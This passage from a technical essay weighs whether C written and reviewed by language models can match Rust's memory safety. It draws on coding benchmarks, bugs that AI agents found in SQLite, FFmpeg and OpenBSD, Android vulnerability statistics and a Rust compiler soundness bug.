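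The researchers then ran four of the agents again with one extra sentence, which asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". Across all 450 tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol's share of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models improved by more than 15 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely changed. On memory safety, the three that improved reached about 50%, so about half of their attempts still failed. The three can evidently write more secure code than they do by default, so it is worth asking for it when having a model write C.

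### Small error rates in large programs

A better model would fail less often on each task, but a C program is safe only if all of its functions are. In the libheif case, all six models received the same description of the function. The version without the check compiled and passed the functional tests, as the others did. Careful writing makes such omissions rarer, but the C++ compiler does not reject them.

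Models are also inconsistent from one task to the next. Claude Fable 5 avoided the flaw at least once in 57 of the 150 scenarios that Wu and colleagues used, but at all three task sizes in only 18.

Dijkstra's formula p^N gives the chance that N functions are all memory-safe, if each is safe with probability p and errors are independent. For 1,000 functions at 99.9% each, that chance was 37%. The 99.9% was only an illustration, and the table shows how much depends on it:

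| Chance that each function is safe | 100 functions | 1,000 functions | 10,000 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If tests remove nine errors out of ten, the 1,000-function program moves from the first row to the second, and its chance of being safe rises from 37% to 90%. If the developer then uses the time saved to have models write ten times as much code, the chance falls back to 37%. For a 10,000-function program to have a 95% chance of being safe, no more than about one function in 195,000 can be unsafe.

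Errors are not independent, because a model that misunderstands who must free a library's memory may make the same mistake in every function that calls the library. Suppose the 1,000 functions form 100 groups of ten, and each group is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Each function is still safe with probability 0.999, but the chance that the whole program is safe rises to 90%, and an unsafe program has at least ten faulty functions.

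The formula also underestimates the risk of memory errors in C because it uses a probability for each function, and two functions that are each reasonable can be unsafe together. If one function frees a block and another keeps a pointer to it, a model that processes them one at a time may miss the problem.

### When the same model writes the code and the tests

Tests work best when the tester does not share the programmer's mistakes. A model that misreads a specification may write code that follows the misreading and then tests that confirm it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters on Python tasks with five models:

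1. Each model wrote ten solutions to each task.
2. The researchers kept one faulty solution per task, the one that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests.
3. In one setting, the model wrote tests in the same conversation, after the faulty code.
4. In the other, the model wrote tests from the task description alone, in a new conversation.

A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected about 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests did not eliminate the difference. Both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the lines on average, so coverage did not explain it either. The cause was probably what the tests expected the program to return.

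*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which models that see buggy code often write tests that assert the buggy behaviour. In the study, coverage was a moderately good guide to a test suite's ability to find bugs when the models had worked from correct code, but not when they had worked from buggy code. A developer who asks a model for C code and then for tests with 95% coverage may get a reassuring number that has little to do with whether the tests can catch the model's errors.

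Tests written in a new conversation are an easy improvement, but they still missed three faults in four. A different model might help more, though different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are substantially more likely to give the same wrong answer if both are accurate overall or come from the same developer. The benchmark by Wu and colleagues is more encouraging. The best single model produced working and secure code for 113 of 450 tasks, while at least one of the six did so for 198. To benefit from all six, someone would have to pick out the secure version, and no model succeeded on the other 252 tasks.

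### Feedback from programs that actually run

Automatic testing is better suited to catching memory errors than wrong answers. A tester has to know the right answer to catch a wrong one, but AddressSanitizer reports an invalid access whatever the program was supposed to print, even if the model that wrote it misunderstood the specification. Konstantinou and colleagues left out programs that crashed, so their 14% figure does not apply directly to memory errors.

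But somebody still has to supply the input that triggers the error, and a model that forgot the empty list when it wrote the code may forget it again in the tests. In one of Wu and colleagues' Java tasks, Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks for a program that imports files. All of them passed, but none used a hostile file. When the hidden tests used one, the program ran the attacker's code. A fuzzer is useful because it can try inputs the programmer didn't think of.

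*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feedback from running generated code improves it. In the paper's system, FALCON, a model writes scripts that attack the code with hostile inputs. FALCON runs each script to find out the result, rather than having the model predict it. If a memory error crashes the program or a sanitizer stops it, FALCON immediately counts a security failure. For less obvious cases, it applies fixed rules and then asks a model to judge the record of the run. The model that wrote the code receives the successful attacks and tries again, for up to five rounds.

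The researchers compared this with three other kinds of feedback, all with GPT-5.4-mini as the programmer. They judged the final code with hidden tests of function and security:

| Feedback | Improvement according to the feedback itself | Improvement on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A model reading the code | 16.0 points | None |
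| Model-written tests with expected results | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, went from 52.9% to 77.3%, beating the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 without repair. In the two rows where a model's opinion of correct behaviour decided the outcome, the reported gains were illusory. This experiment supports antirez's confidence in aggressive testing more than any other here, and also counts against trusting a model's review of its own C.

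The tasks covered several languages and many kinds of weakness, so the gain for memory errors in C is unknown. Wu and colleagues used stronger models but did not compare agents that had sanitizers and fuzzers with agents that lacked them. None of these experiments separately measures memory errors in C written by a frontier agent with those tools, although some programmers propose this practice as a replacement for Rust.

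The evidence on that practice is mostly individual accounts. In October 2025, a developer who posts on Hacker News as lifthrasiir described writing a moderately sized C library entirely with Google's Gemini. The developer thought the code was better than expected and better than most C programmers would write, but had to steer the model constantly to avoid inefficient or less safe code. Extensive fuzzing then caught at least two serious problems. When another commenter pointed out that fuzzing without Valgrind or a sanitizer gives little assurance, lifthrasiir agreed that the fuzzing had provided only "minimal" confidence and that greater confidence would take much more work.

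## Memory errors found in heavily tested C

Few C programs are tested as heavily as the database SQLite, or have been fuzzed for as many years as the video library FFmpeg. Researchers have still found memory errors in both, some of them very old, and language models found several of the most recent. Tests missed these errors for different reasons, which matter for C that models write and test.

### SQLite's tests

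SQLite is a database engine that other programs include as a library, and nearly every phone and web browser contains it. The library has about 155,800 lines of C. The SQLite developers count about 92 million lines of tests and test scripts, 590 times as many. They maintain four separate sets:

- The Tcl tests, which they use in daily development, have 51,445 cases.
- TH3, a set written in C, has 50,362 cases, which run with many different settings. A run before a release makes about 248.5 million tests.
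- SQL Logic Test sends 7.2 million queries to SQLite and to four rival databases and compares the answers.
- dbsqlfuzz is a fuzzer that changes the query and the database file at the same time. It tries at least 500 million cases a day.

The developers also simulate failures. One group of tests makes the first memory allocation in an operation fail, then the second, and so on until the operation finishes without reaching a failure. Others imitate disk errors and power cuts. Before each release the developers run part of the suite under Valgrind, and they repeat the tests on builds that check for undefined behaviour.

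In July 2009, the TH3 tests reached what SQLite calls 100% modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a standard from aviation software. Branch coverage requires every branch to go both ways at least once. MC/DC also requires each part of a compound condition to take both outcomes and to affect the result. The 100% figure covers SQLite's core but not optional extensions such as text search.

SQLite's tests reached full MC/DC coverage in 2009, but this did not make the code resistant to hostile input. After the fuzzer AFL appeared in 2014, fuzzers found many problems in SQLite. The developers think full coverage and resistance to hostile input conflict, because MC/DC discourages defensive checks that no test can trigger, and fuzzers find more problems in code without those checks. They now spend most of their testing time on fuzzing.

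### Why SQLite's developers stay with C

SQLite's developers prefer C because it is fast and stable, and because almost any other language can easily call a C library. They also say that a rewrite in a safe language would probably introduce far more bugs than it fixed. That is a serious argument for code tested this heavily, but it does not apply to new programs.

They also object that a safe language adds a branch to check each array index. In correct code the failing side of that branch never runs, so no test suite can cover every branch of the compiled program.

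Going without Rust's automatic checks to keep branch coverage complete would give up a protection, and SQLite's own practice suggests a way to avoid this. Its developers wrap many defensive conditions in macros called `ALWAYS` and `NEVER`, which remove those branches from the build that measures coverage but leave them in the released library. A Rust compiler would need a similar option for its automatic checks. SQLite's developers do not rule out moving to Rust. Their conditions include tools for measuring branch coverage of compiled code and a way to recover when memory runs out.

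### An index of minus two

In October 2024 a model-driven agent called Big Sleep found a write outside an array in a development version of SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024), the security team that built the agent with Google DeepMind, gave it recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related problems. The search led to `generate_series`, an extension that produces a table of numbers. Simplified, the faulty code was:

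```c
int slot[7];
int col = constraint->column - 1;    /* should be 0, 1 or 2 */
assert(col >= 0 && col <= 2);        /* absent from release builds */
slot[col] = i;
```

SQLite uses column number −1 for a row's built-in identifier. A query that filtered on the identifier set `col` to −2, so the last line wrote to memory before the start of the array. The `assert` contained the right condition and would have stopped the program, but the released version of SQLite omits assertions because the core has 6,754 of them and runs about three times slower with them on. Rust keeps its bounds checks in release builds.

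Fuzzers had missed the error partly because of their setup. OSS-Fuzz tested a build without the extension, and another harness contained an older copy of the function that did not have the mistake. The researchers then checked that the sample inputs contained the necessary keywords and fuzzed a suitable build for 150 processor-hours, but still did not find the error. The faulty line also handles valid columns, so a fuzzer can reach it without triggering the error.

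The SQLite error is weaker evidence than Voss suggests in *Six Bugs That Never Existed*. Voss presents it as an error in code with perfect coverage, but it was in an extension, and SQLite's coverage figure excludes extensions. The developers also fixed the error on the day they received the report, before any official release contained it. Google's researchers thought at the time that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent.

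### Errors in SQLite's released versions

Several later errors did reach users. They appear in SQLite's own list of reported vulnerabilities and in SQLite's *Recent News* (2026):

| Error | Fixed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Write past a heap buffer in the function `concat_ws` | February 2025 | A separator of more than 2 MB |
| Read past an array after a faulty optimisation | May 2025 | Hostile SQL |
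| Read past an array after an integer overflow | June 2025 | Hostile SQL |
| Access outside an array in the text-search extension FTS5 | July 2025 | A corrupt database |
| Write past a heap buffer in FTS5 | June 2026 | Hostile SQL, with a protective setting off |

The first three were in the core, where the developers require full coverage. `concat_ws` joins pieces of text with a separator between them. It first calculates the length of the result, and a very long separator could make that length overflow its integer type and wrap around. The function then requested too little memory and wrote past the end. Tests with short separators can run every line and branch of such a function without causing the overflow.

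That error entered SQLite in November 2023 and remained for more than 15 months, long enough that dbsqlfuzz, at 500 million cases a day, would have tried over 200 billion. The faulty optimisation remained in the code for about two and a half years.

SQLite's developers object that few of these reports describe real vulnerabilities, because an attacker must be able to run arbitrary SQL or supply a malicious database file, and most applications allow neither. An attacker who can run any SQL can already tie up the machine with a legal query. This is a fair reply to inflated severity scores, but it does not apply to every report. Big Sleep also found the integer overflow of June 2025, which, according to The Hacker News (2025), affected all earlier versions. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying it was "only known to threat actors" and at risk of exploitation.

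Counts of vulnerability reports are a poor guide because reports can be fabricated. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* describes an account that posted fabricated reports to the public vulnerability system. Six of them described supposedly critical memory errors in SQLite, in functions that did not exist in the versions cited. By contrast, SQLite's developers confirmed and fixed the five errors in the table.

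### FFmpeg's slice counter

Nearly every major service that handles video uses FFmpeg to decode it, and security researchers have tested it with millions of generated files. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues) described a 16-year-old memory error that Anthropic's model had found in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a very common video format.

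An H.264 frame consists of slices, and each slice is a run of blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When the decoder smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes needs the neighbouring block's pixels, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice owns each block. In simplified form:

```c
uint16_t owner[BLOCKS];               /* 16-bit entries */
int slice_num;                        /* 32-bit counter, no upper limit */

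memset(owner, -1, sizeof owner);      /* every entry becomes 65535 */

if (owner[left] == slice_num) {
    /* same slice: use the left neighbour */
}
```

The decoder's table used 65,535 to mark a block that no slice owned. Slices are numbered from 0, so a frame with 65,536 slices has a slice numbered 65,535. When the decoder processed a block of that slice at the edge of the frame, the table's filler entry matched the slice number, so the decoder treated a nonexistent block as a neighbour and wrote outside its memory.

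Both outcomes of the `if` occur in ordinary video, so the match at slice 65,535 gives a fuzzer no new branch to record. Counting how often the program takes each branch does not help much either, because AFL groups all counts from 128 upward together and can't distinguish 200 slices from 60,000.

Reaching the right state by chance is also unlikely, because real video uses only a few slices per frame. If the slices do not overlap, a frame needs at least 4,096 by 4,096 pixels to hold 65,536 of them. Each slice has its own header, so the file would be hundreds of kilobytes, far larger than the inputs fuzzers usually use.

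The clash between marker and slice number dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues do not rate it as critical, because an attacker could write only a few bytes and would struggle to turn that into a working attack. Safe Rust would have allowed the same clash, but its bounds check would have stopped the program before the write. A Rust programmer could also avoid the clash by giving the table entries the type `Option<u16>`, in which "no owner" cannot equal any slice number.

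In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described another error in the image library CGIF that tests with full code coverage could miss. The library assumed that compressed data is never longer than the original. This is almost always true, but the compression method builds a table of repeated patterns and inserts an extra marker when the table is full. Certain sequences of data could therefore make the output longer than the input and overflow the output buffer. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found the error by working out how the compression method behaves.

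### OpenBSD's impossible condition

The flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD dated from 1998, when the project added a feature that lets a computer report which parts of a data stream have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the missing ranges. When a report arrives, the system may delete a range from the list and may also add one to the end.

If the code deleted the only range and added another in the same step, it would write through a null pointer. This required two seemingly incompatible conditions, that the reported position be below the missing range and also above everything received so far. Both comparisons could come out true because the code did not check the start of the reported range and compared positions by subtracting 32-bit numbers. For a position about two billion away from the real ones, the subtraction overflowed and both conditions appeared to hold, so a remote attacker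 could crash the machine.

Safe Rust has no null pointers, and its compiler would have made the programmer specify what happens when the list is empty. But if the programmer had made the code panic in that case, the machine could still have crashed.

Carlini and colleagues ran their search on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen other findings, but this crash was the most serious. That partly supports the case for careful C, since a strong model searched a large system and found nothing that would let an attacker take control.

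### The totals

Individual cases do not show how common such errors are. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
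| Known to have a patch | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. However, Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, so some may be false alarms. Only about 12% of the reported vulnerabilities had a known patch, partly because fixes take time.

Anthropic does not break the totals down by language or type of error, but it lists public records for some of the findings. Of the 95 listed entries in CVE, the standard public register of vulnerabilities, 65 were out-of-bounds or use-after-free errors. Sixty-three of those, about two thirds of the list, were in C or C++, and two were in Rust. A few faults are listed twice, but this barely changes the share.

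No one has published the share for projects that OSS-Fuzz already tests, though the list includes long-standing members such as OpenSSL, Wireshark and ImageMagick. The closest evidence comes from Carlini and colleagues, who ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where outside data enters a program) in roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two least severe of five categories, and in ten fully patched programs it took complete control of what the program ran next.

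These figures don't show how common memory errors are in C. The 95 public entries are under 2% of the reports, and they are public because a disclosure period has ended or a maintainer has published an advisory. Anthropic's researchers also focused their early searches on memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them automatically. Researchers seldom publish case reports on programs where they found nothing, and both Google and Anthropic have an interest in showing what their models can do.

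### Whether model review can replace a guarantee

One interpretation of these cases is that testing was never enough, since some of the best-tested C in the world contained memory errors for years. Another is that the errors lasted only because fuzzers cannot reason about code, as models now can. If a model can find a flaw that fuzzers missed for 16 years, it can review C before release, and the reviewed code may have no memory errors left.

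Evidence on both cost and report quality supports the second reading. Finding the FFmpeg flaw and several others took a few hundred runs and about $10,000, which a large project could afford before a release. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, said that AI-made security reports had recently changed from obvious rubbish to real findings (quoted in Willison, 2026).

SQLite provides the best evidence that such a search can run out of errors to find. In *Forum split*, Hipp (2026) announced a separate forum for AI-generated reports on 17 May because so many were arriving. The SQLite (2026) notes for the 26 June patch release attribute most of the fixes to problems found by AIs, as do the notes for the 24 July release. Voss reports that by August fewer reports were arriving and the remaining ones were "increasingly insignificant".

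But code can still contain errors after the reports stop, because a later model may find more. In the OSS-Fuzz experiment, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two least severe categories, while its Mythos Preview, announced in April, caused 595. A developer who fixed everything Opus 4.6 found and then declared the code clean would have been proved wrong two months later in many of these projects.

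The argument for model review also depends on AddressSanitizer, which can confirm memory errors but not their absence. When a model reports an error, it can supply an input that triggers the error, and AddressSanitizer can check it by running the program on that input. Carlini and colleagues therefore had no false alarms in their FFmpeg work. When a model reports that a program has no memory errors, there is no input to run, so the developer has only the model's report to rely on.

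More reviews help, but by how much depends on whether they miss different things. Suppose a program has 20 memory errors and each review catches any given error with probability 95%:

- After one review, the chance that no errors remain is 0.95^20, or 36%.
- After two independent reviews, each error survives with probability 0.05², or 0.25%, and the chance that none remain is 95%.
- If the model never recognises one of the 20 errors, the chance stays at zero however often it repeats the review.

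A developer can estimate how many errors remain by comparing two reviews, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by catching fish twice and counting the repeats. Suppose one review finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The first review found 20 of the second's 30, so it probably catches about two thirds of all errors, which suggests a total of 60. The two reviews together found 50, so about ten remain. This assumes the reviews are independent. If the models doing the reviews share blind spots, as the research on correlated errors suggests they often do, their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low.

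Even a very good review covers only one version of a program. SQLite released version 3.53.0 on 9 April 2026 and followed it with four patch releases by 24 July. Each change can break an assumption elsewhere in the code, as the 2010 rewrite of FFmpeg did, so the developers would have to repeat enough of the review to catch such breaks. Rust's compiler repeats its checks on safe code at every build.

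According to Willison (2026), SQLite's developers accept bug reports from AI agents if they include a reproducible test case, but refuse code written by agents. Since SQLite does not take patches from the public either, this policy is weak evidence about the quality of model-written C.

C reviewed by language models may have no more exploitable errors than Rust. If a project reviews every change with the strongest available model, very few errors may remain, and attackers may never find them. But an attacker with a stronger model can later search the same code again, and devices that no one updates will still be running it.

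## Vulnerability rates in deployed Rust and C

Even a thorough search of one program shows only whether that program contains errors. To learn how often C and Rust programmers put memory errors into software that people rely on, researchers have to count vulnerabilities in both languages over several years, ideally within one project. Google has published the best-known count of this kind, for Android.

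### Android's figures

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for Android's C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million lines. Vander Stoep cautiously describes this roughly 5,000-fold difference as a reduction of more than a thousandfold. Google does not appear to have published newer rates in 2026.

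The total number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android has fallen too. Android's security bulletins list vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, including those Google's own staff find. According to Google (2022), the bulletins listed 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022. Google (2024) projected 36 for 2024.

Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old C and C++. Vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code, because people find and fix them as code ages. Google estimates from how long vulnerabilities have lasted in Android and the Chromium browser that five-year-old code has about a seventh as many per line as new code. Its developers therefore wrote more and more new code in Rust, Java and Kotlin and let the old code mature. Google acknowledged in 2022 that other factors, such as more fuzzing and a hardened memory allocator, may have contributed,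 but other projects that made the same changes had not seen a similar decline.

Vander Stoep also compared Rust and C++ changes, grouped by size and made only by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. Google rolled back (withdrew after accepting) medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review and needed about 20% fewer revisions.

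These results weaken the complaint that Rust slows people down, at least for a team with several years of practice. Developers roll back changes for many reasons, so the results don't measure memory safety. Rust changes may also go more often into new components that little else depends on.

### The near miss

The one Rust flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a decoder for the AVIF image format. Its unsafe code could write past the end of a buffer, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that this could have let an attacker run code remotely. Google fixed the flaw before any public release contained it, but gave it a CVE number so the patch would get high priority.

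Scudo, Android's default memory allocator, also made the flaw unexploitable. Scudo puts guard pages, which are areas of memory that no program may touch, around large blocks. This overflow was linear, meaning it wrote one byte after another, so it would hit a guard page and crash the program before it reached other data. Such crashes helped Google find the error, but the crash reports did not clearly show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the investigation. Google does not yet require phone makers to use Scudo, so the flaw might have been exploitable on some phones.

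### How much of the gap other causes could explain

Android's figures are observational. Its Rust is newer than most of its C++, does different jobs, and has partly different authors. Rough calculations show how much some of these differences could affect the figures.

Google's published rate is based on only one flaw in 5 million lines, so it could be too low by chance. If the true rate were 0.95 flaws per million lines, Google would still have had about a 5% chance of finding at most one. The true rate could therefore be almost five times the published one, but it is probably not much higher than that.

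The published rate is probably too low because some flaws in new code have not been found yet. About 1.5 million of Android's 5 million lines of Rust existed at the end of 2022. Suppose developers added the other 3.5 million evenly over the next three years, and that a flaw goes unfound for four years on average, as the more pessimistic of Google's two estimates implies. People would then have found about 37% of the flaws by late 2025, and the true rate would be nearly three times the published one. If flaws in Rust went unfound for 20 years on average, people would have found about 9% of them, and the true rate would be about 11 times the published one.

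The figure of 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines of C may be too high as an average. In 2022 Google gave that density for "many" C and C++ components, and its examples were media, Bluetooth and NFC, which all process data from outside the phone. Ten years at the 2019 rate in the bulletins would be about 2,200 vulnerabilities, or about 110 per million lines, assuming Android has 20 million lines of C and C++. The bulletins leave out less severe flaws, so the real density is probably higher than 110.

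With all three corrections (using the four-year lifetime), Rust's rate rises to about 2.6 per million lines and C's falls to 110. C's rate is still about 40 times higher.

Google uses Rust in parts of Android where bugs could do harm, including Keystore2, which manages encryption keys, and code for internet name lookups and ultra-wideband radio. In April 2026, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*, Google also described adding Rust code to the Pixel 10's modem to read replies from DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. But many of these components are new designs, and programmers who replace an old component can avoid mistakes they already know about.

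The first programmers to adopt Rust may also be unusually careful. Their care could plausibly make their code several times safer, but a fortyfold difference between engineers at the same company would be surprising. The fairest comparison would be with new C++ that the same developers wrote in the same years, but Google has not published a vulnerability rate for that code.

The number of known flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. Google's bulletins listed around 20 vulnerabilities a month in the four years to 2022. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more than 200 in a single month, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same software. Google measured its Rust vulnerability rate before this surge, so a breakdown of the 2026 flaws by language would be a good test of that rate.

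### Unsafe code in the count

Unsafe blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. Xylakant, a commenter on Hacker News, calculated that those lines would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities if unsafe Rust were as dangerous as C, whereas Google has found one. Another commenter, menaerus, called that rate unbelievable for such complex code and wondered what incentive Google had to publish it. Google has an interest in showing that its investment in Rust paid off, but menaerus offered no competing estimate.

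The corrections above weaken Xylakant's argument but don't overturn it. If the unsafe code had C's rate of 110 vulnerabilities per million lines, and only 37% of flaws have been found so far, Google should have found about eight by now. Finding one is still fewer than expected, but it is much weaker evidence than finding one when 200 were expected.

If unsafe Rust were as dangerous as C and safe Rust had no memory errors, Rust's overall rate would be 4% of C's, a 25-fold reduction. The dangerous share is somewhat more than 4%, because errors can also come from safe code in the same module, as the `set_len` example showed. The cautious estimate of a fortyfold gap is therefore close to what we would expect from the compiler's guarantee alone.

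The published ratio of 5,000 would mean that unsafe Rust is about 200 times safer than C. Vander Stoep suggests some reasons why unsafe Rust might be safer, including that reviewers give unsafe blocks extra attention and that programmers tend to wrap them in small modules. Those reasons are sensible, but Android's data isn't enough to separate their effect from those of age, chance and an unrepresentative C figure.

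### The 70% statistic

People often say that 70% of serious vulnerabilities are memory errors. The figure has two main sources. In February 2019 Microsoft engineers told a security conference that around 70% of the company's security updates over the previous 12 years had addressed memory errors, according to a ZDNet report in Slashdot's *Chromium Project Finds 70% of Its Serious Security Bugs Are Memory Safety*. In July, Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) gave the same figure for the share of memory errors among the vulnerabilities that the company assigns a CVE number each year.

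The Chromium project, which develops the code behind Google's Chrome browser, reported the same share in May 2020. Chromium's *Memory safety* bases this figure on 912 high- or critical-severity bugs since 2015 that affected the stable version of Chrome. Half of the memory errors were use-after-free bugs, which would be more than 300 of the kind that Rust's ownership rules prevent.

Gaynor's *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security* collects several figures from other projects for the share of vulnerabilities caused by memory-safety errors, including two for Apple's operating systems. The share is much lower for curl, which is written in C, according to *Making it harder to do wrong* (2023).

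| Software | Vulnerabilities counted | Share from memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft products | All with a CVE number, each year | About 70% |
| Chrome, 2015 to 2020 | 912 of high or critical severity | About 70% |
| iOS 12 | 261 | 66.3% |
| macOS Mojave | 298 | 71.5% |
| curl, to December 2023 | 150 | 40.6% |
| Android, 2019 | Those in the security bulletins | 76% |
| Android, 2024 | Those in the security bulletins | 24% |

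curl's figure counts "C mistakes", which its developers think a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented. By 2025, the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by memory-safety bugs had fallen below 20%.

Sutter, a leading C++ expert, calls the 70% figure misleading in *Podcast interview*, his defence of the language. The figure is easy to misread because it describes vulnerabilities found in a few very large products, most of them written in C and C++. It does not measure the number of vulnerabilities per line or the chance that a given C program has one.

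The share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors can also stay the same while a program gets much safer. If a product has 70 memory errors and 30 other vulnerabilities, and better testing removes half of each, the share is still 70%. Microsoft (2019) observed that its share persisted despite intense code review, training and static analysis. Those efforts may still have worked, since a constant share shows only that they did not reduce memory errors faster than other vulnerabilities. Android's falling share is more informative because the number of memory errors fell too.

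Memory errors also deserve attention because they tend to be severe. In 2022 they made up 36% of the vulnerabilities in Android's bulletins but 86% of the critical ones. Other flaws, such as a faulty permission check, usually expose only one kind of data.

### Why raw counts of CVEs mislead

CVE counts for Rust and C are hard to compare because programmers report flaws in the two languages by different rules. The Rust developer Kobzol explained in *Memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (June 2026) that a Rust library is considered at fault if any safe caller could cause undefined behaviour through it, whereas in C people usually blame the caller.

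The growable array from earlier shows how this works. Here is a C function that reads one element:

```c
/* i must be less than a->len */
int get(const struct ints *a, size_t i) {
    return a->data[i];
}
```

Any C programmer would accept this. If a program passes an index that an attacker chose, the program has the vulnerability, and the CVE names the program. In Rust, a library might offer the same function without a bounds check:

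```rust
pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> i32 {
    unsafe { *self.data.add(i) }
}
```

The function isn't marked `unsafe`, so the library has a soundness bug and may receive a CVE, even if no program has ever passed the function a bad index. By the same standard, C's `strcpy`, which copies text without being given the size of the destination buffer, would itself have a CVE.

Differences in how vulnerabilities are counted can inflate the totals for either language. Rust's vulnerability list includes errors that no real program could trigger. In C, one dangerous function can lead to separate CVEs in dozens of programs, while a single fix in a Rust library would protect all of its callers.

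*What constitutes a vulnerability?* argues that requesting CVEs for such Rust bugs is "silly at best and harmful at worst" because it invites false comparisons with C. Its example is a bug in a standard library function that repeats a piece of text, which could cause a memory error only if a program called the function in a particular way. *Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined 186 reports of Rust bugs, including every Rust CVE for memory safety at the time. Many were mild soundness issues of this kind.

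In the online discussion of Kobzol's post, the commenter fweimer doubted that the rule could be so absolute and asked whether a Rust library that panics unexpectedly has a denial-of-service vulnerability. The answer depends on how programs use the library, and treating every such case as a vulnerability would produce "pointless noise". The objection concerns panics, not memory errors, but it shows that even for Rust the line between a bug and a vulnerability is partly a matter of convention.

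Android's figures largely avoid this problem because one company triages the flaws in both languages. They still depend on whether unreleased flaws are counted. The CrabbyAVIF flaw has a CVE number although it never reached a user, so a count of only released vulnerabilities in Android's Rust would have been zero.

### No rates for model-written C

Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for deployed C written by language models, but Android's figures can suggest how good such C would have to be. Suppose models introduced vulnerabilities as often as Android's programmers did, and additional testing and review caught 99% of them. At 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines, ten would remain, 50 times Rust's published rate. At the lower estimate of 110, about one would remain, fewer than the pessimistic estimate of 2.6 for Rust.

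The field data do not rule out that model-written C could match Rust. But Google's reviews, fuzzing and sanitizers had already missed the flaws in its bulletins, and to match Rust, the additional process would have to catch 99% of those. Android's numbers also fell because its developers wrote less new code in unsafe languages, whereas a team that has models write large amounts of new C would be adding unsafe code.

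Researchers could start to measure the vulnerability rate of agent-written code by following the pull requests in which Amplifying found traces of coding agents and counting how many later need a security fix. They would need a matching set of changes written by people for comparison. If vulnerabilities still last two and a half to four years on average, only 22% to 33% of those in new code will be found in its first year, though models that search for flaws may find them sooner.

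## Holes found in Rust's own guarantee

Android's one known Rust flaw was in `unsafe` code, but compiler bugs can also cause flaws. RustBelt's proof does not cover `rustc`, which sometimes accepts programs that break Rust's rules. In 2026, people and models found several of these compiler bugs, as well as unsound code in Rust's standard library.

### A short-lived reference in a long-lived field

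On 13 October 2026 a programmer called jsnell reported in issue 164250 of the Rust Project's public tracker that the compiler accepts a program that reads freed memory without using `unsafe`. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) explains how the error works.

A Rust type can set conditions on what it holds. The condition `T: 'static` means that the contents must either stay valid for the whole run of the program or contain no references at all. This type has that condition:

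```rust
struct Keeper<T: 'static> { item: Option<T> }

impl<T: 'static> Drop for Keeper<T> {
    fn drop(&mut self) { /* may move item into a global list */ }
}

fn main() {
    let text = String::from("short-lived");
    let mut k = Keeper { item: None };
    k.item = Some(&text);    // should be rejected, but compiles
}
```

The `drop` function is a destructor, which runs automatically when Rust releases a `Keeper`. The condition allows the destructor to move the item into a global list that lasts until the program ends. But `text` is a local variable, so a reference to it must not go into that list. The compiler should reject the last assignment but accepts it.

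The destructor in jsnell's program stores the reference in a global list. The program then releases the text, creates another string, and prints what the list points to. It prints the new string, most likely because it now occupies the same memory. AddressSanitizer reports the error.

The flaw seems to affect more than assignments to fields. The contributor maxdexh triggered it by putting two values into an array, and suspects that the compiler generally skips lifetime conditions when it checks whether two types match. Variants of the program compile on versions as old as Rust 1.4, from 2015.

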